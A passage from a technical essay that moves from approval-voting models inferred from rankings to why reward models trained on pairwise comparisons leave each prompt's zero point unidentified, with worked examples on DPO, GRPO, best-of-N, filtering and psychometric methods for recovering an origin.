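$$A = 6, \qquad B = 5+4p, \qquad C = 4+11p$$

A wins if *p* is below 2/11, or about 18%, and C wins if it is higher. B never wins, because it passes A only when *p* exceeds 1/4, and C already leads by then with at least 6.75. B could win when voters were free to put their cutoffs anywhere. Setting *p* = 1/2 gives the Borda order, with C at 9.5, B at 7 and A at 6.

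B can win only if the C≻B≻A voters approve a second choice more often than the others do, which the model rules out. When two of those four voters approved a second choice and nobody else did, B won with 7 approvals. An analyst who knew that 2 of the 15 voters approved two candidates, and who assumed independence, would set *p* = 2/15, expect about 5.5 approvals each for B and C, and wrongly name A as the winner. Knowing the exact distribution of ballot sizes doesn't help if size depends on the ranking.

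The number of candidates voters approve could easily depend on how they rank them. The C≻B≻A voters may think that B and C are about equally good and A is awful, while A's supporters dislike both rivals. Regenwetter and Grofman cite earlier work showing that the model can accommodate some biases of this kind, such as when one party runs two candidates and its opponent runs one. But an analyst who has only rankings can't check whether voters with one ranking approve more candidates than voters with another.

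The formulas also give only expected totals, and with just fifteen voters the actual totals can produce a different winner. If each voter independently has a 20% chance of approving a second choice, the expected totals put C first and B last, yet B wins outright about 12% of the time. With 15,000 voters in the same proportions, B would almost never win outright.

### When the sizes are unknown

An analyst who accepts independence but knows nothing about ballot sizes can be sure that x's expected approval total is at least as high as y's only if, for every *s*, at least as many voters rank x in their top *s* as rank y there.

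If this condition holds, every term in the first sum for x is at least as large as the matching term for y. If it fails for some *s*, the voters might all approve exactly *s* options, and y would then have the higher approval total.

Without the independence assumption, only unanimity guaranteed that x would match or beat y. Under that assumption, a simple majority for x guarantees that its expected approval total is at least as high as y's when x and y are the only two answers.

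For the fifteen voters, independence doesn't determine the order of any pair. A has the most first places, with 6 to B's 5 and C's 4, but the fewest first and second places combined, with 6 to B's 9 and C's 15. B leads C on first places but trails it on the combined count. As *p* rises from 0 to 1, the expected order changes from A, B, C to A, C, B, then to C, A, B and finally to C, B, A. The model excludes only the two orders with B first.

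Even when the condition settles the order completely, it doesn't limit how many people approve each option.

### Evidence from approval elections

Regenwetter and his co-authors mainly used the model in the opposite direction, to infer rankings from approval ballots. Approval ballots show how many candidates each voter approved, and an analyst who starts with rankings doesn't have that information.

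In the Mathematical Association election that Regenwetter and Grofman analyze, 43% of the ballots approving one candidate named the eventual winner, 38% the runner-up and 19% the candidate who came third. Under the model, these are also the candidates' shares of first places among all voters. Of the 469 ballots approving two candidates, 68 left out the winner, 141 the runner-up and 260 the third candidate. So under the model, the winner is last in 14.5% of rankings, the runner-up in 30.1% and the third candidate in 55.4%. Each candidate is second in the remaining rankings.

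This procedure also tests the model. If a candidate appears on a larger share of one-approval ballots than of two-approval ballots, her inferred share of second places is negative, so the model must be wrong. This doesn't happen for any candidate in the Mathematical Association data.

The inferred rankings put the winner ahead of the runner-up, and the runner-up ahead of the third candidate, both on first places and on the top two places combined. Under independence, the approval order would therefore have been the same with any mixture of ballot sizes. Regenwetter and Grofman find that the Borda count gives this order too, which is what we would expect when every scoring rule agrees. But the approval shares depend heavily on the ballot sizes:

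| Ballot sizes | Winner | Runner-up | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 46% | 40% | 21% |
| Everyone approves one | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| Everyone approves two | 86% | 70% | 45% |
| 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally common | 57% | 52% | 41% |

An analyst who had these rankings and assumed that all four sizes were equally common would get the order right. She would also conclude that the winner and the runner-up each had the approval of more than half the voters, when in fact each fell short of half. (The first row can't count as a successful prediction, because the rankings came from the same ballots.)

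In *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners*, Regenwetter and Grofman (1998) applied the method to ten three-candidate approval elections, some of them mock elections. In all seven that met the model's conditions, approval voting chose the Borda winner, and there was strong evidence that it chose the Condorcet winner where one existed. Only one of the seven could have had circular majorities. Regenwetter and Tsetlin later found that, under certain statistical assumptions, approval voting tended to agree with scoring rules, particularly Borda, wherever the data supported a solid inference.

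That result makes a Borda count of the rankings a reasonable first guess at the approval winner in elections like these, but it is weaker evidence that ballot size is independent of ranking. The three elections that failed the test were small, with 128, 68 and 58 ballots, of which only five, one and one, respectively, approved exactly two candidates. When there is only one such ballot, the model fails automatically if anybody voted only for the candidate it leaves out. These failures may be due more to a shortage of data than to the voters.

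Passing the test doesn't establish independence either. Suppose three of the six A≻C≻B voters, one of the five B≻C≻A voters and two of the four C≻B≻A voters also approve their second choice. Ballot size then depends on ranking, but the ballots still pass the test. The model estimates that 44% of voters rank B first and 33% rank A first, when the true figures are 33% and 40%.

Low turnout is another problem. Regenwetter and Tsetlin warn that many of the existing elections, including one at the Society for Social Choice and Welfare, allow only low statistical confidence in the inferences drawn from them. In Regenwetter and colleagues' table, only four of the Society's 71 ballots approved exactly two candidates. Two of the four left out candidate b and two left out candidate c, so the model implies that voters split evenly between b and c, although c received 30 approvals and b only 15.

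### Different models, different majorities

Regenwetter and colleagues also compare the size-independent model with a simpler *topset* model. In the version they use, a voter is indifferent among the candidates she approves and among those she doesn't. She prefers x to y only if she approves x and not y.

The paper illustrates the difference with 65 invented ballots. Twenty voters approve only A, ten only B and ten only C. One approves A and B, four approve A and C, and five approve B and C. Five approve all three candidates and ten approve none. A has 30 approvals, C has 24 and B has 21.

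Under the topset model, A beats B by 24 voters to 15 and also beats C, so A is the Condorcet winner. The size-independent model gives a different result. Half of the ten two-candidate ballots leave out A, which under this model implies that half of the voters rank A last. Half of the one-candidate ballots name A, which implies that the other half of the voters rank A first. A therefore ties with both rivals, while C beats B. The first analysis could be used to defend approval voting and the second to criticize it.

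The models disagreed less in real data. Of twelve approval elections, nine met the conditions of the size-independent model. The two models agreed fully in three of those nine and partly in the other six. The topset model always gives a clear answer, and its majorities always match the approval order, but no set of approval ballots could refute it. The size-independent model is testable but often leaves several majority orders possible. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend checking whether a conclusion still holds under a different model, which is also good advice for predicting approvals from rankings.

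(Some models dispense with rankings altogether. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, in *Learning Real-Life Approval Elections*, study one where each candidate has their own probability of approval and voters approve each candidate independently of the others. Rankings alone don't supply those probabilities.)

### Approval ballots leave rankings open too

Even if the size-independent model is exactly right, unlimited approval data usually don't identify how many voters have each ranking. Suppose one group of three voters has the rankings x≻y≻z, y≻z≻x and z≻x≻y, and another has x≻z≻y, z≻y≻x and y≻x≻z. In both groups, each option is ranked first once, and each pair of options fills the top two places once. The model therefore predicts the same approval ballots for both groups, even though two voters in the first prefer x to y and only one in the second does.

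An analyst can replace voters of the first kind with equal numbers of the second kind, until one of the rankings runs out, without changing the predicted ballots. Regenwetter and Grofman restate a 1997 theorem by Doignon and Regenwetter that, for three options, the distribution of rankings is unique only if some option never occupies some position, which they consider unlikely in real data. In the Mathematical Association election, the share of voters who preferred the runner-up to the winner could be anything from 37.9% to 52.4%, so the ballots don't determine who would have won a two-way vote. The Borda scores are still identified, because they depend only on how often each candidate occupies each position.

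The gap between the number of parameters and the data available to estimate them widens quickly with more options. With three options, the model has 8 free parameters, and the ballot frequencies provide 7 independent numbers. With five options, there are 124 parameters and 31 numbers.

Without a model, a single approval ballot is compatible with many rankings. A sincere nurse who approves two of five answers could rank those two in either order and the other three in any of six orders, so 12 rankings are possible. If she approves all five or none, all 120 rankings are possible.

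Terzopoulou and colleagues ask which rules for counting rankings can elect the approval winner if we choose, among the rankings compatible with the approvals, those that favor that winner. Suitable rankings always exist for the Borda count, but not always for rules that count each rater's top *K* options, with *K* of 2 or more, as with the three raters who accept only x and the two who accept y and z.

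Assuming more about the electorate narrows the possibilities. *Recovering Single-Crossing Preferences From Approval Ballots* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) studies *single-crossing* electorates, where voters can be lined up so that the preference between any two candidates changes at most once along the line. Voters on a left–right political spectrum can fit this pattern. The paper presents an efficient algorithm that finds a single-crossing set of rankings compatible with the approval ballots, or reports that none exists. Other single-crossing sets may fit the same ballots. For example, if every voter approves every candidate, any single-crossing set of rankings fits.

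## Why reward models trained on comparisons have no zero point

A reward model trained on comparisons gives every response a score, but the scores for each prompt include an unknown constant. If an answer about ibuprofen scores 2.5, a developer can't tell from that score whether the answer is good enough to show a patient, and collecting more comparisons won't help.

### The offset cancels

Take any reward function *r(x, y)* and any function *c(x)* that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Add the two together to get a new reward, *r′(x, y)* = *r(x, y)* + *c(x)*. For two responses to the same prompt,

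$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)\;=\;r(x,y_1)+c(x)-r(x,y_2)-c(x)\;=\;r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on this difference, so the two rewards give every choice the same probability and fit any set of comparisons equally well.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They note that equivalent rewards also give the same predictions under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several responses. Asking raters to rank five answers instead of two therefore still doesn't determine that function.

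The offset can differ for every prompt, so a dataset with 100,000 prompts leaves 100,000 constants unidentified. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains this in terms of which items people compare. If comparisons link all the items in a fixed set closely enough, the scores are identified up to one shared constant. But if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. The usual RLHF data have this problem for every prompt, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. Comparing answers across prompts would reduce the unknown constants to one, but the cutoff would still be unidentified.

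### Two prompts with the same data

Suppose the true reward measures how far an answer is above or below the nurse's cutoff, so she accepts any answer with a reward above zero. Two answers to one prompt have rewards of +3 and +2, and two answers to another prompt have rewards of −1 and −2. She would let a patient read both answers to the first prompt and neither answer to the second.

The better answer scores 1 point higher in each pair, so under the Bradley–Terry model she picks it 73% of the time on both prompts. A million comparisons of each pair would give about 731,000 choices for the better answer for each prompt.

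A reward model could fit these data perfectly by scoring both pairs at 0.5 and −0.5. The offset is −2.5 for the first prompt and +1.5 for the second. Now suppose a developer looks for a pass mark:

| Pass mark | Accepts | False acceptances | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.5 | All four answers | 2 | 0 |
| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | The better answer to each prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Above 0.5 | Nothing | 0 | 2 |

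Every pass mark misclassifies two of the four answers, which is no better than tossing a coin for each. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the scores already predict the nurse's choices exactly.

### What inconsistent choices add

Unlike a ranking, the reward model did recover the size of the gap between the answers in each pair, which is 1. It could do this only because the nurse sometimes picks the worse answer. If she makes fewer mistakes as the gap widens, the frequency of her mistakes measures the gap. If she always picked the better answer, her choices would be the same whether the gap was 0.1 or 10, and they would show only the order.

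Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this. In their setting, unlimited comparisons by a rater who makes this kind of mistake reveal more about the reward than those by a perfect rater. They warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

Suppose raters pick the better answer 73% of the time in one pair and 95% in another. With logistic noise, the score gaps are 1 and 3. With normally distributed noise, the same percentages imply gaps of about 0.62 and 1.67 standard deviations, so the second gap is 2.7 times the first rather than 3 times. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a broader family of models by assuming that the score difference has a logistic distribution. We can't tell from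 a single percentage whether that assumption is right.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a more serious problem that occurs when raters don't read carefully and rely on habits, such as favouring concise answers or familiar formats. Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a habit perfectly, and the fitted reward then includes it. Without further restrictions, many combinations of reward, attention and habit explain the same choices, so even the distances between scores are identified only if we assume a particular model of how people choose.

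The offset is worse off, because it cancels under logistic and normal noise alike. Both models use only the difference between two scores. (Some comparisons can reveal the sign of a reward, such as those between stretches of an agent's behaviour of unequal length, which Skalse and colleagues also study. Raters of chatbot answers don't normally make them.)

### Where the zero comes from

A trained reward model still outputs a specific number for each response, and some of those numbers are positive. Since the comparisons allow any offset, something other than the comparisons must determine the model's offset.

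Sometimes the developer sets the zero point by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that the model needs one constraint on the location of the scores, and makes them sum to zero. Rafailov and colleagues report that earlier RLHF work shifted rewards to have a mean of zero for every prompt. After such *mean-centring*, a positive score means "better than the average of these responses". This is Weber's above-average rule, and it fails in the same way when all the answers are good or all are bad.

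Other developers add a penalty for large scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wanted to combine several reward models, for example by taking the lowest score that any of them gave a response. They point out that this is meaningless if each model has its own offset. Suppose one model scores answers A and B at 11 and 10, while a second scores them at 0 and 2. The lowest scores are 0 for A and 2 for B, so B wins. If we then subtract 12 from both of the first model's scores, which changes none of its predictions, the lowest scores become −1 for A and −2 for B, so A wins.

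Their remedy adds a small penalty to the training objective, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. If the scores in a pair sum to *s*, adding an offset *c* to both changes the penalty to

$$\eta\,(s+2c)^2$$

where *η* is a small positive number. The fit to the rater's choice doesn't change, so if the model can shift each prompt freely, training will move *c* to −*s*/2, where the two scores sum to zero. This happens however small *η* is. In the two-prompt example, both pairs end up at 0.5 and −0.5. The penalty makes the scores unique, as Eisenstein and colleagues intended, and it lets them combine models sensibly. But it puts zero halfway between whichever two responses the rater happened to see.

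*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) scores the work of coding agents, penalising large scores and re-centring them after every step of the fit. This is reasonable in this case because the later calculations use only relative values.

Even without centring or penalties, training can't set each prompt's offset independently, because the same weights score the responses to every prompt. Suppose the network learns from thousands of comparisons that medical answers mentioning the risk to the kidneys tend to win. It may then give low scores to all five of the nurse's answers if they all omit that risk, even though no rater compared them with a better answer.

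Scores that line up across prompts could be useful, but the comparisons don't guarantee them. A network that gave 4 extra points to every answer to a long prompt would fit the data equally well, because the extra points cancel when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Even if the scores did line up perfectly across prompts, a developer could add 100 to all of them without making the fit any worse.

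In practice, reward model scores vary a lot between prompts in ways that human ratings don't. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured what share of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. For the human helpfulness ratings in the validation set of HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated responses, the estimated share was about zero. For six reward models, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings, it was between 34% and 64%. So the answers to a patient's question can score high for reasons that have little to do with how helpful people find them.

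### A test for whether the data are enough

An unidentified offset isn't always a problem. Skalse and colleagues provide a test that separates the harmless cases from the harmful ones. Let *f(R)* be what unlimited data would show if *R* were the true reward, and let *g(R)* be the result that a developer wants to compute from the reward. The data are sufficient for that use if, for every pair of rewards,

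$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

All rewards that fit the data must give the same result. If they do, it doesn't matter which one training finds.

For acceptability, *f(R)* is the list of choice probabilities for every pair of answers to the same prompt, and *g(R)* is the list of answers above the cutoff. One counterexample is enough to fail the test and show that comparisons are insufficient. A reward that scores two answers +3 and +2 gives the same choice probabilities as one that scores them −1 and −2, but both answers are acceptable under the first reward and neither is under the second.

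If a reward model has learned only from comparisons, processing its scores afterwards also can't recover a cutoff that the comparisons left out. Skalse and colleagues show that whatever we compute from an ambiguous quantity inherits its ambiguity. This applies to rescaling the scores, converting them to percentiles or squeezing them between 0 and 1.

The test checks whether a pass mark is guaranteed to be recoverable, given unlimited data and raters who follow the assumed model of choice. A developer whose data fail the test may still find a workable pass mark by luck or because the network generalises well, but the comparisons alone give no reason to expect this.

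The same test sorts the common uses of a reward model:

| Use | Effect of adding *c(x)* to the scores |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of N responses | None |
| Policy optimisation with a KL penalty | None on the best policy |
| Group-relative advantages | None |
| Abstaining when the best score is too low | Changes which prompts get an answer |
| Stopping at the first score above a fixed mark | Changes when generation stops |
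| Filtering a dataset by score | Changes which responses remain |
| Keeping an average score above a limit | Changes whether the system complies |
| Judging which prompt is harder | Can reverse the answer |

### Uses where the offset cancels

Best-of-N is the simplest case, because it uses only the order of the scores, and adding the same constant to all N leaves the order unchanged. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a true numerical reward exists when people only compare responses. They therefore judge methods by *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a system's responses win against those from another source, such as the original model. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this standard if the reward model orders pairs of responses accurately enough. But a system with a high win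 rate can still fail on every prompt. If the original model's medical answers are all dangerous, a system can beat them nearly every time by returning the least dangerous one.

Policy optimisation, the last step of RLHF, uses the distances between scores as well as their order. Developers usually train the language model to earn a high reward while staying close to a *reference model*, normally the version from before this step. They measure how far the two have drifted apart with the KL divergence, multiply it by a constant *β*, and subtract the result from the reward. If *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the reference model gives response *y*, the best policy is

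$$\pi(y\mid x)\;=\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}$$

where *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding *c(x)* to the reward multiplies the numerator by *e*<sup>*c(x)/β*</sup>. It also multiplies every term of *Z(x)* by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. Rafailov and colleagues therefore say that any reward from the right equivalence class will do for this purpose.

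Suppose the reference model gives each of two possible answers half the time, and *β* = 1. If the rewards are 3 and 2 on one prompt and −1 and −2 on another, the trained model gives the better answer 73% of the time on both. Training has moved the model equally far towards the answer people prefer. But both answers to the second prompt fall below zero, the threshold for an acceptable answer, so a patient gets an unacceptable answer every time.

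Many developers now generate a group of responses to the same prompt and compare them with one another. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) typically gives response *i* the *advantage*

$$A_i\;=\;\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where *r̄* is the group's average reward and *σ<sub>r</sub>* is its standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An offset raises *r<sub>i</sub>* and *r̄* equally and leaves the standard deviation alone, so it disappears. *PaTaRM* (2025), which trains a judge of responses in this way, counts it as a benefit that the method needs no absolute labels.

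Rewards of 3 and 2 give advantages of +1 and −1, and so do rewards of −1 and −2. Training therefore encourages the answer at −1 as strongly as the answer at +3, and discourages the answer at +2, which the nurse would have accepted. This is what we want if the aim is to improve on the present model. However, counting the responses with positive advantages does not give the number of good ones.

### Uses where the offset matters

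To decide when to abstain, a system must compare scores with a pass mark, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt can turn an abstention into an answer. In the two-prompt example, the system should answer the first prompt and abstain on the second, but both prompts have the same fitted scores, so it must treat them alike.

Stopping early is more complicated, because a system might do it for two reasons. One is that another attempt probably wouldn't improve the response enough to be worth making. The expected improvement depends on how far new scores are likely to exceed the best one so far, so the offset cancels. The other reason is that the system has already found a response that is good enough, and judging that requires a cutoff.

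Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, mainly deal with the first reason. They observe that a fixed reward threshold is inadequate because typical rewards vary greatly from prompt to prompt, even with the same reward model. For each prompt, they estimate the score *κ* that only 1% of the language model's responses would exceed. They then give a response with score *v* an "acceptance rate" of

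$$\min\left\{\frac{2e^{v}}{e^{v}+e^{\kappa}},\;1\right\}$$

The acceptance rate is twice the Bradley–Terry chance of beating a response at the benchmark, capped at 1. A response that scores 1 below the benchmark is accepted 54% of the time. Any offset shifts the response's score *v* and the benchmark *κ* equally, so it cancels.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. For target acceptance rates of 75% or more, it needed 15–35% fewer responses than a fixed N that reached the same rate. They also interpret the acceptance rate as roughly the chance that a user accepts the response. This doesn't follow, because it assumes that users always accept a response as good as the model's top 1%. If the model produces only dangerous medical answers to a prompt, the formula still gives the best of them an acceptance rate of 100%.

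Filtering a dataset can also go wrong. Suppose a developer wants to keep the best two of the four answers in the two-prompt example, which are the ones at +3 and +2. If the scores are 0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts, the developer will keep the better answer to each prompt, and so drop a good answer and keep a bad one.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, an earlier set of rated responses, with four responses per prompt. They kept the highest-scoring 30% of responses and checked how helpful human raters had found them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Then they adjusted the scores and selected again. The adjustment subtracted the average score of some separately generated responses to the same prompt, which left the rankings within each prompt unchanged.

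The responses chosen by raw score had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average lowered the rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The raw offsets therefore contained useful information about which prompts had good answers, even for the three models that learned from comparisons. Those models lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, although their training objective does not reward getting the offset right. The most likely explanation is the network's shared weights.

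Raw scores therefore have some meaning across prompts, but they are not reliable enough for a pass mark. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a mark that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer prompts, it kept 26–35% in the other half. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46–60% for five of the six models. Some of that rise may reflect better responses, since the two datasets have different sources. They also used human ratings to choose a mark that would limit the share of unhelpful responses. This mark was more stable, and the share stayed within five percentage points for four of the six models.

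They also trained small reward models on ratings to test whether information about each prompt's average would help. One version learned the correct average rating for each prompt, another learned averages shuffled between prompts, and a third learned only the differences within each prompt. With the larger of two network sizes, the first version selected responses rated about 0.12 points higher than those the third selected. But the third was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt, getting 76.1% of pairs right against 75.3%, so a developer choosing between them by the usual accuracy test would have picked the worse filter.

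These effects are modest on a four-point scale, and a preliminary experiment found no difference in language models fine-tuned on the filtered data. The effects still show that ratings contain information that within-prompt differences leave out. If a model learns to predict ratings directly, adding an offset makes its predictions worse, so training moves the offset towards the value that the ratings imply.

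A constraint depends on the offset too. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average safety score is at least 0, and the safety scores come from a reward model trained on judgements of which response is safer. Adding *c(x)* to the scores changes the average by the average of *c(x)*. Depending on the offset, every policy or no policy satisfies the constraint, even though the scores fit the judgements equally well in either case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends an extra calibration step before using such scores to block unsafe responses or to decide which model should handle a request. The step converts scores to probabilities, and fitting it requires examples labelled as right or wrong.

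Developers may also want to know which prompts are hard so that they can put more effort into them. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats a prompt as harder if the reference model's responses to it get lower rewards. The paper acknowledges that average reward can't define difficulty consistently unless the reward scales for different prompts share anchor points. With the centred scores above, the prompt with two good answers looks exactly as hard as the prompt with two bad ones.

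### Scores relative to a reference response

Several methods remove the offset by measuring a response against other responses to the same prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), an early example, subtracts a reference reward, *r*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*), and then applies a curve that flattens out at high values, so that a response already well above the reference gains little from further improvement. The curve needs a reference because its effect depends on where zero is. In a test on helpfulness, using the curve with a reference of 0 for all prompts did not improve the results. The paper's explanation is partly that a single constant isn't a meaningful reference when each prompt has its own offset.

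*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) applies the logistic function to the difference between a response's reward and a reference response's reward. The result is the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that a rater prefers the response to the reference. The method averages these probabilities when there are several references. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) replaces a response's score with the share of new responses from the language model that would score lower. It does this so that it can subtract a penalty for waiting from the value of a better response. That subtraction makes little sense with raw rewards when they range from 2 to 3 for one prompt and from −40 to 10 for another.

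These transformed scores lie between 0 and 1 and don't depend on the offset. They work well for training and for deciding whether to try again, but they are easy to misread as probabilities of success. A score of 0.73 may mean only that an answer with a reward of −1 beats a reference answer with a reward of −2.

The choice of comparison responses also matters. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted averages for responses from different language models, the loss in quality varied with the model, because each model's responses set a different baseline. If a reference response were known to lie exactly at the cutoff, any response that beat it would be above the cutoff. But someone would first have to judge the reference on its own merits, and that judgement would supply the absolute information that comparisons lack.

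### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)\;=\;\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;+\;\beta\log Z(x)$$

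The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is an offset and cancels when we compare two responses. DPO can therefore leave it out, which is fortunate because *Z(x)* is a sum over all possible responses and is expensive to estimate. What remains is the *implicit reward*:

$$\hat r(x,y)\;=\;\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Training adjusts the language model until differences in implicit reward predict the raters' choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every equivalence class of rewards contains a reward of this implicit form, so the method loses no information that could be learned from comparisons.

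The zero of the implicit reward has a clear meaning, unlike that of an ordinary reward model. The logarithm is zero when the trained model and the reference model give a response the same probability. The implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.

In the two-prompt example, the reference model gives each answer half the time and *β* = 1. The best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, so its implicit reward is log(0.73/0.5), or about 0.38. The other answer's is log(0.27/0.5), or about −0.62. These values are the same for both prompts:

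| Answer | Distance from the nurse's cutoff | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, better | +3 | 0.38 |
| First prompt, worse | +2 | −0.62 |
| Second prompt, better | −1 | 0.38 |
| Second prompt, worse | −2 | −0.62 |

An answer that the nurse would withhold has a positive implicit reward, while one she would happily show has a negative one.

A language model's probabilities must add up to 1, so if training makes some responses to a prompt more likely, it must make others less likely. Unless training leaves the probabilities of all the responses unchanged, at least one response will have a positive implicit reward and at least one will have a negative one, whatever the value of *β* or the amount of training data. A developer who used zero as the pass mark would therefore approve at least one response to every such prompt, even when every response was dangerous.

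## Comparisons that can reveal a zero point

An offset cancels because every option in a comparison includes it exactly once. Comparisons can therefore reveal the zero point if one option has a known value, or if its value follows from the values of the others. By 1960, psychologists had found more than one way to set up such comparisons. Every method relies on an assumption that can't be fully tested with the comparisons.

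### Bundles

Suppose someone chooses repeatedly among gift a, gift b and the two together, and her choices give scores of 5, 4 and 7. Each score is the option's value plus the same unknown offset *c*. If the bundle is worth the sum of its parts, then

$$(v_a+c)+(v_b+c)-(v_a+v_b+c)\;=\;c$$

The sum of the two single scores includes the offset twice, and the bundle's score includes it once. Subtracting the bundle's score from the sum therefore gives the offset, 5 + 4 − 7 = 2, so the gifts are worth 3 and 2. Adding 10 to all three scores changes no predicted choice. It also leaves the gifts' values unchanged, because the calculated offset rises by 10 as well, to 12.

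An analyst who knows only how a person ranks the options can still learn whether an option's value is positive or negative. If the person prefers a and b together to b alone, then a must have a positive value, which a ranking of single options could not show.

Thurstone and Jones published this method in 1957 in *The Rational Origin for Measuring Subjective Values*. People chose between single birthday gifts and pairs of gifts. A "rational origin" is a meaningful zero, in this case the value of receiving nothing.

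The method could in principle separate the two prompts that gave identical data in the previous section. Measured from the nurse's cutoff, the better answer to the first prompt was worth +3 and the better answer to the second −1. Suppose a patient asks both questions, and the nurse must choose between sending the first answer alone and sending both. If values add and an unanswered question counts as zero, the first answer alone is worth +3 and both are worth +2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would send both 27% of the time, compared with 73% if the second answer were worth +1.

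### When values do not add

The calculation treats any interaction between the items as part of the offset. Below, only the value of the pair changes. The gifts are worth 3 and 2 on their own, and the true offset is 2.

| How the gifts combine | True value of the pair | Score of the pair | Estimated offset | Estimated values of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values add | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 and 2 |
| b is redundant next to a | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 and 0 |
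| They get in each other's way | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 and −1 |
| Each improves the other | 8 | 10 | −1 | 6 and 5 |

The method treats good items as worthless when they are redundant, and it overvalues items that complement each other. For example, if a left shoe and a right shoe are each worth nothing alone but 6 as a pair, the method values each shoe at 6.

Two answers to the same medical question are a poor bundle for this reason. If they agree, the second adds little, and if they contradict each other, the patient may be worse off than with either one. Answers to unrelated questions are more promising. Gifts have a different problem because people can throw away what they don't want. An unwanted gift therefore never makes a bundle much worse, so the method can't easily show that the gift has negative value.

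With only two items, the data can't test additivity. With three items and all three pairs, each pair gives its own estimate of the offset, and the estimates should agree. Suppose the values are 3, 2 and 1, with an offset of 2. If only the first two items overlap, and their pair is worth a point less than their sum, the estimates are 3, 2 and 2, and the disagreement reveals the problem. But if each item after the first lowers a bundle's value by a point, perhaps because it is a nuisance to carry, all three estimates agree on the wrong offset, 3. Offering all three items together wouldn't reveal the error either, because that bundle loses 2 points, which makes its total match what the wrong values predict.

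Böckenholt's *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) presents three methods that may locate the origin and compares *nested models*, where one model is a restricted version of another. For bundles, the restricted model could require a bundle's value to equal the sum of its items' values, while the larger model adds a separate adjustment for each pair. If the restricted model fit much worse, that would be evidence against additivity, but a good fit would not rule out a constant penalty for each extra item.

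### Lotteries

Three years after Thurstone and Jones, Shuford, Jones and Bock used choices between lotteries to estimate the values of four birthday gifts (*A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*). The earlier experiment had included all four gifts, and the zero is again the value of receiving nothing.

A lottery can reveal the offset between an option's score and its value. For example, gift a is worth 3 and scores 5, so the offset is 2. A coin toss between gift a and nothing is worth 1.5 to someone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities, so it scores 3.5. Doubling that score counts the gift's value once and the offset twice, so subtracting the gift's score leaves the offset, 2 × 3.5 − 5 = 2.

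Nobody in this example receives two gifts, so redundancy can't occur. The method instead assumes that people value a 50% chance of a gift half as much as the gift itself. If someone treats that 50% chance as a 40% chance, the lottery scores 3.2, the estimated offset falls to 1.4 and the gift seems to be worth 3.6.

### Sequences of different lengths

In reinforcement learning, an agent's behaviour is a sequence of steps, each with its own reward. Skalse and colleagues define the *return* of a sequence as

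$$G\;=\;R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2R_2+\cdots$$

where *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Additivity is part of this definition, so a longer sequence works like a bundle.

Their proof uses a *fragment*, a finite stretch of behaviour, with no steps in it at all. Its return is zero whatever the reward function is. Suppose raters compare this empty fragment with a single step of reward *R*, following the Bradley–Terry formula with the rewards multiplied by a known constant *β* that measures how consistently they choose. If *P* is the share who prefer the step, then

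$$R\;=\;\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

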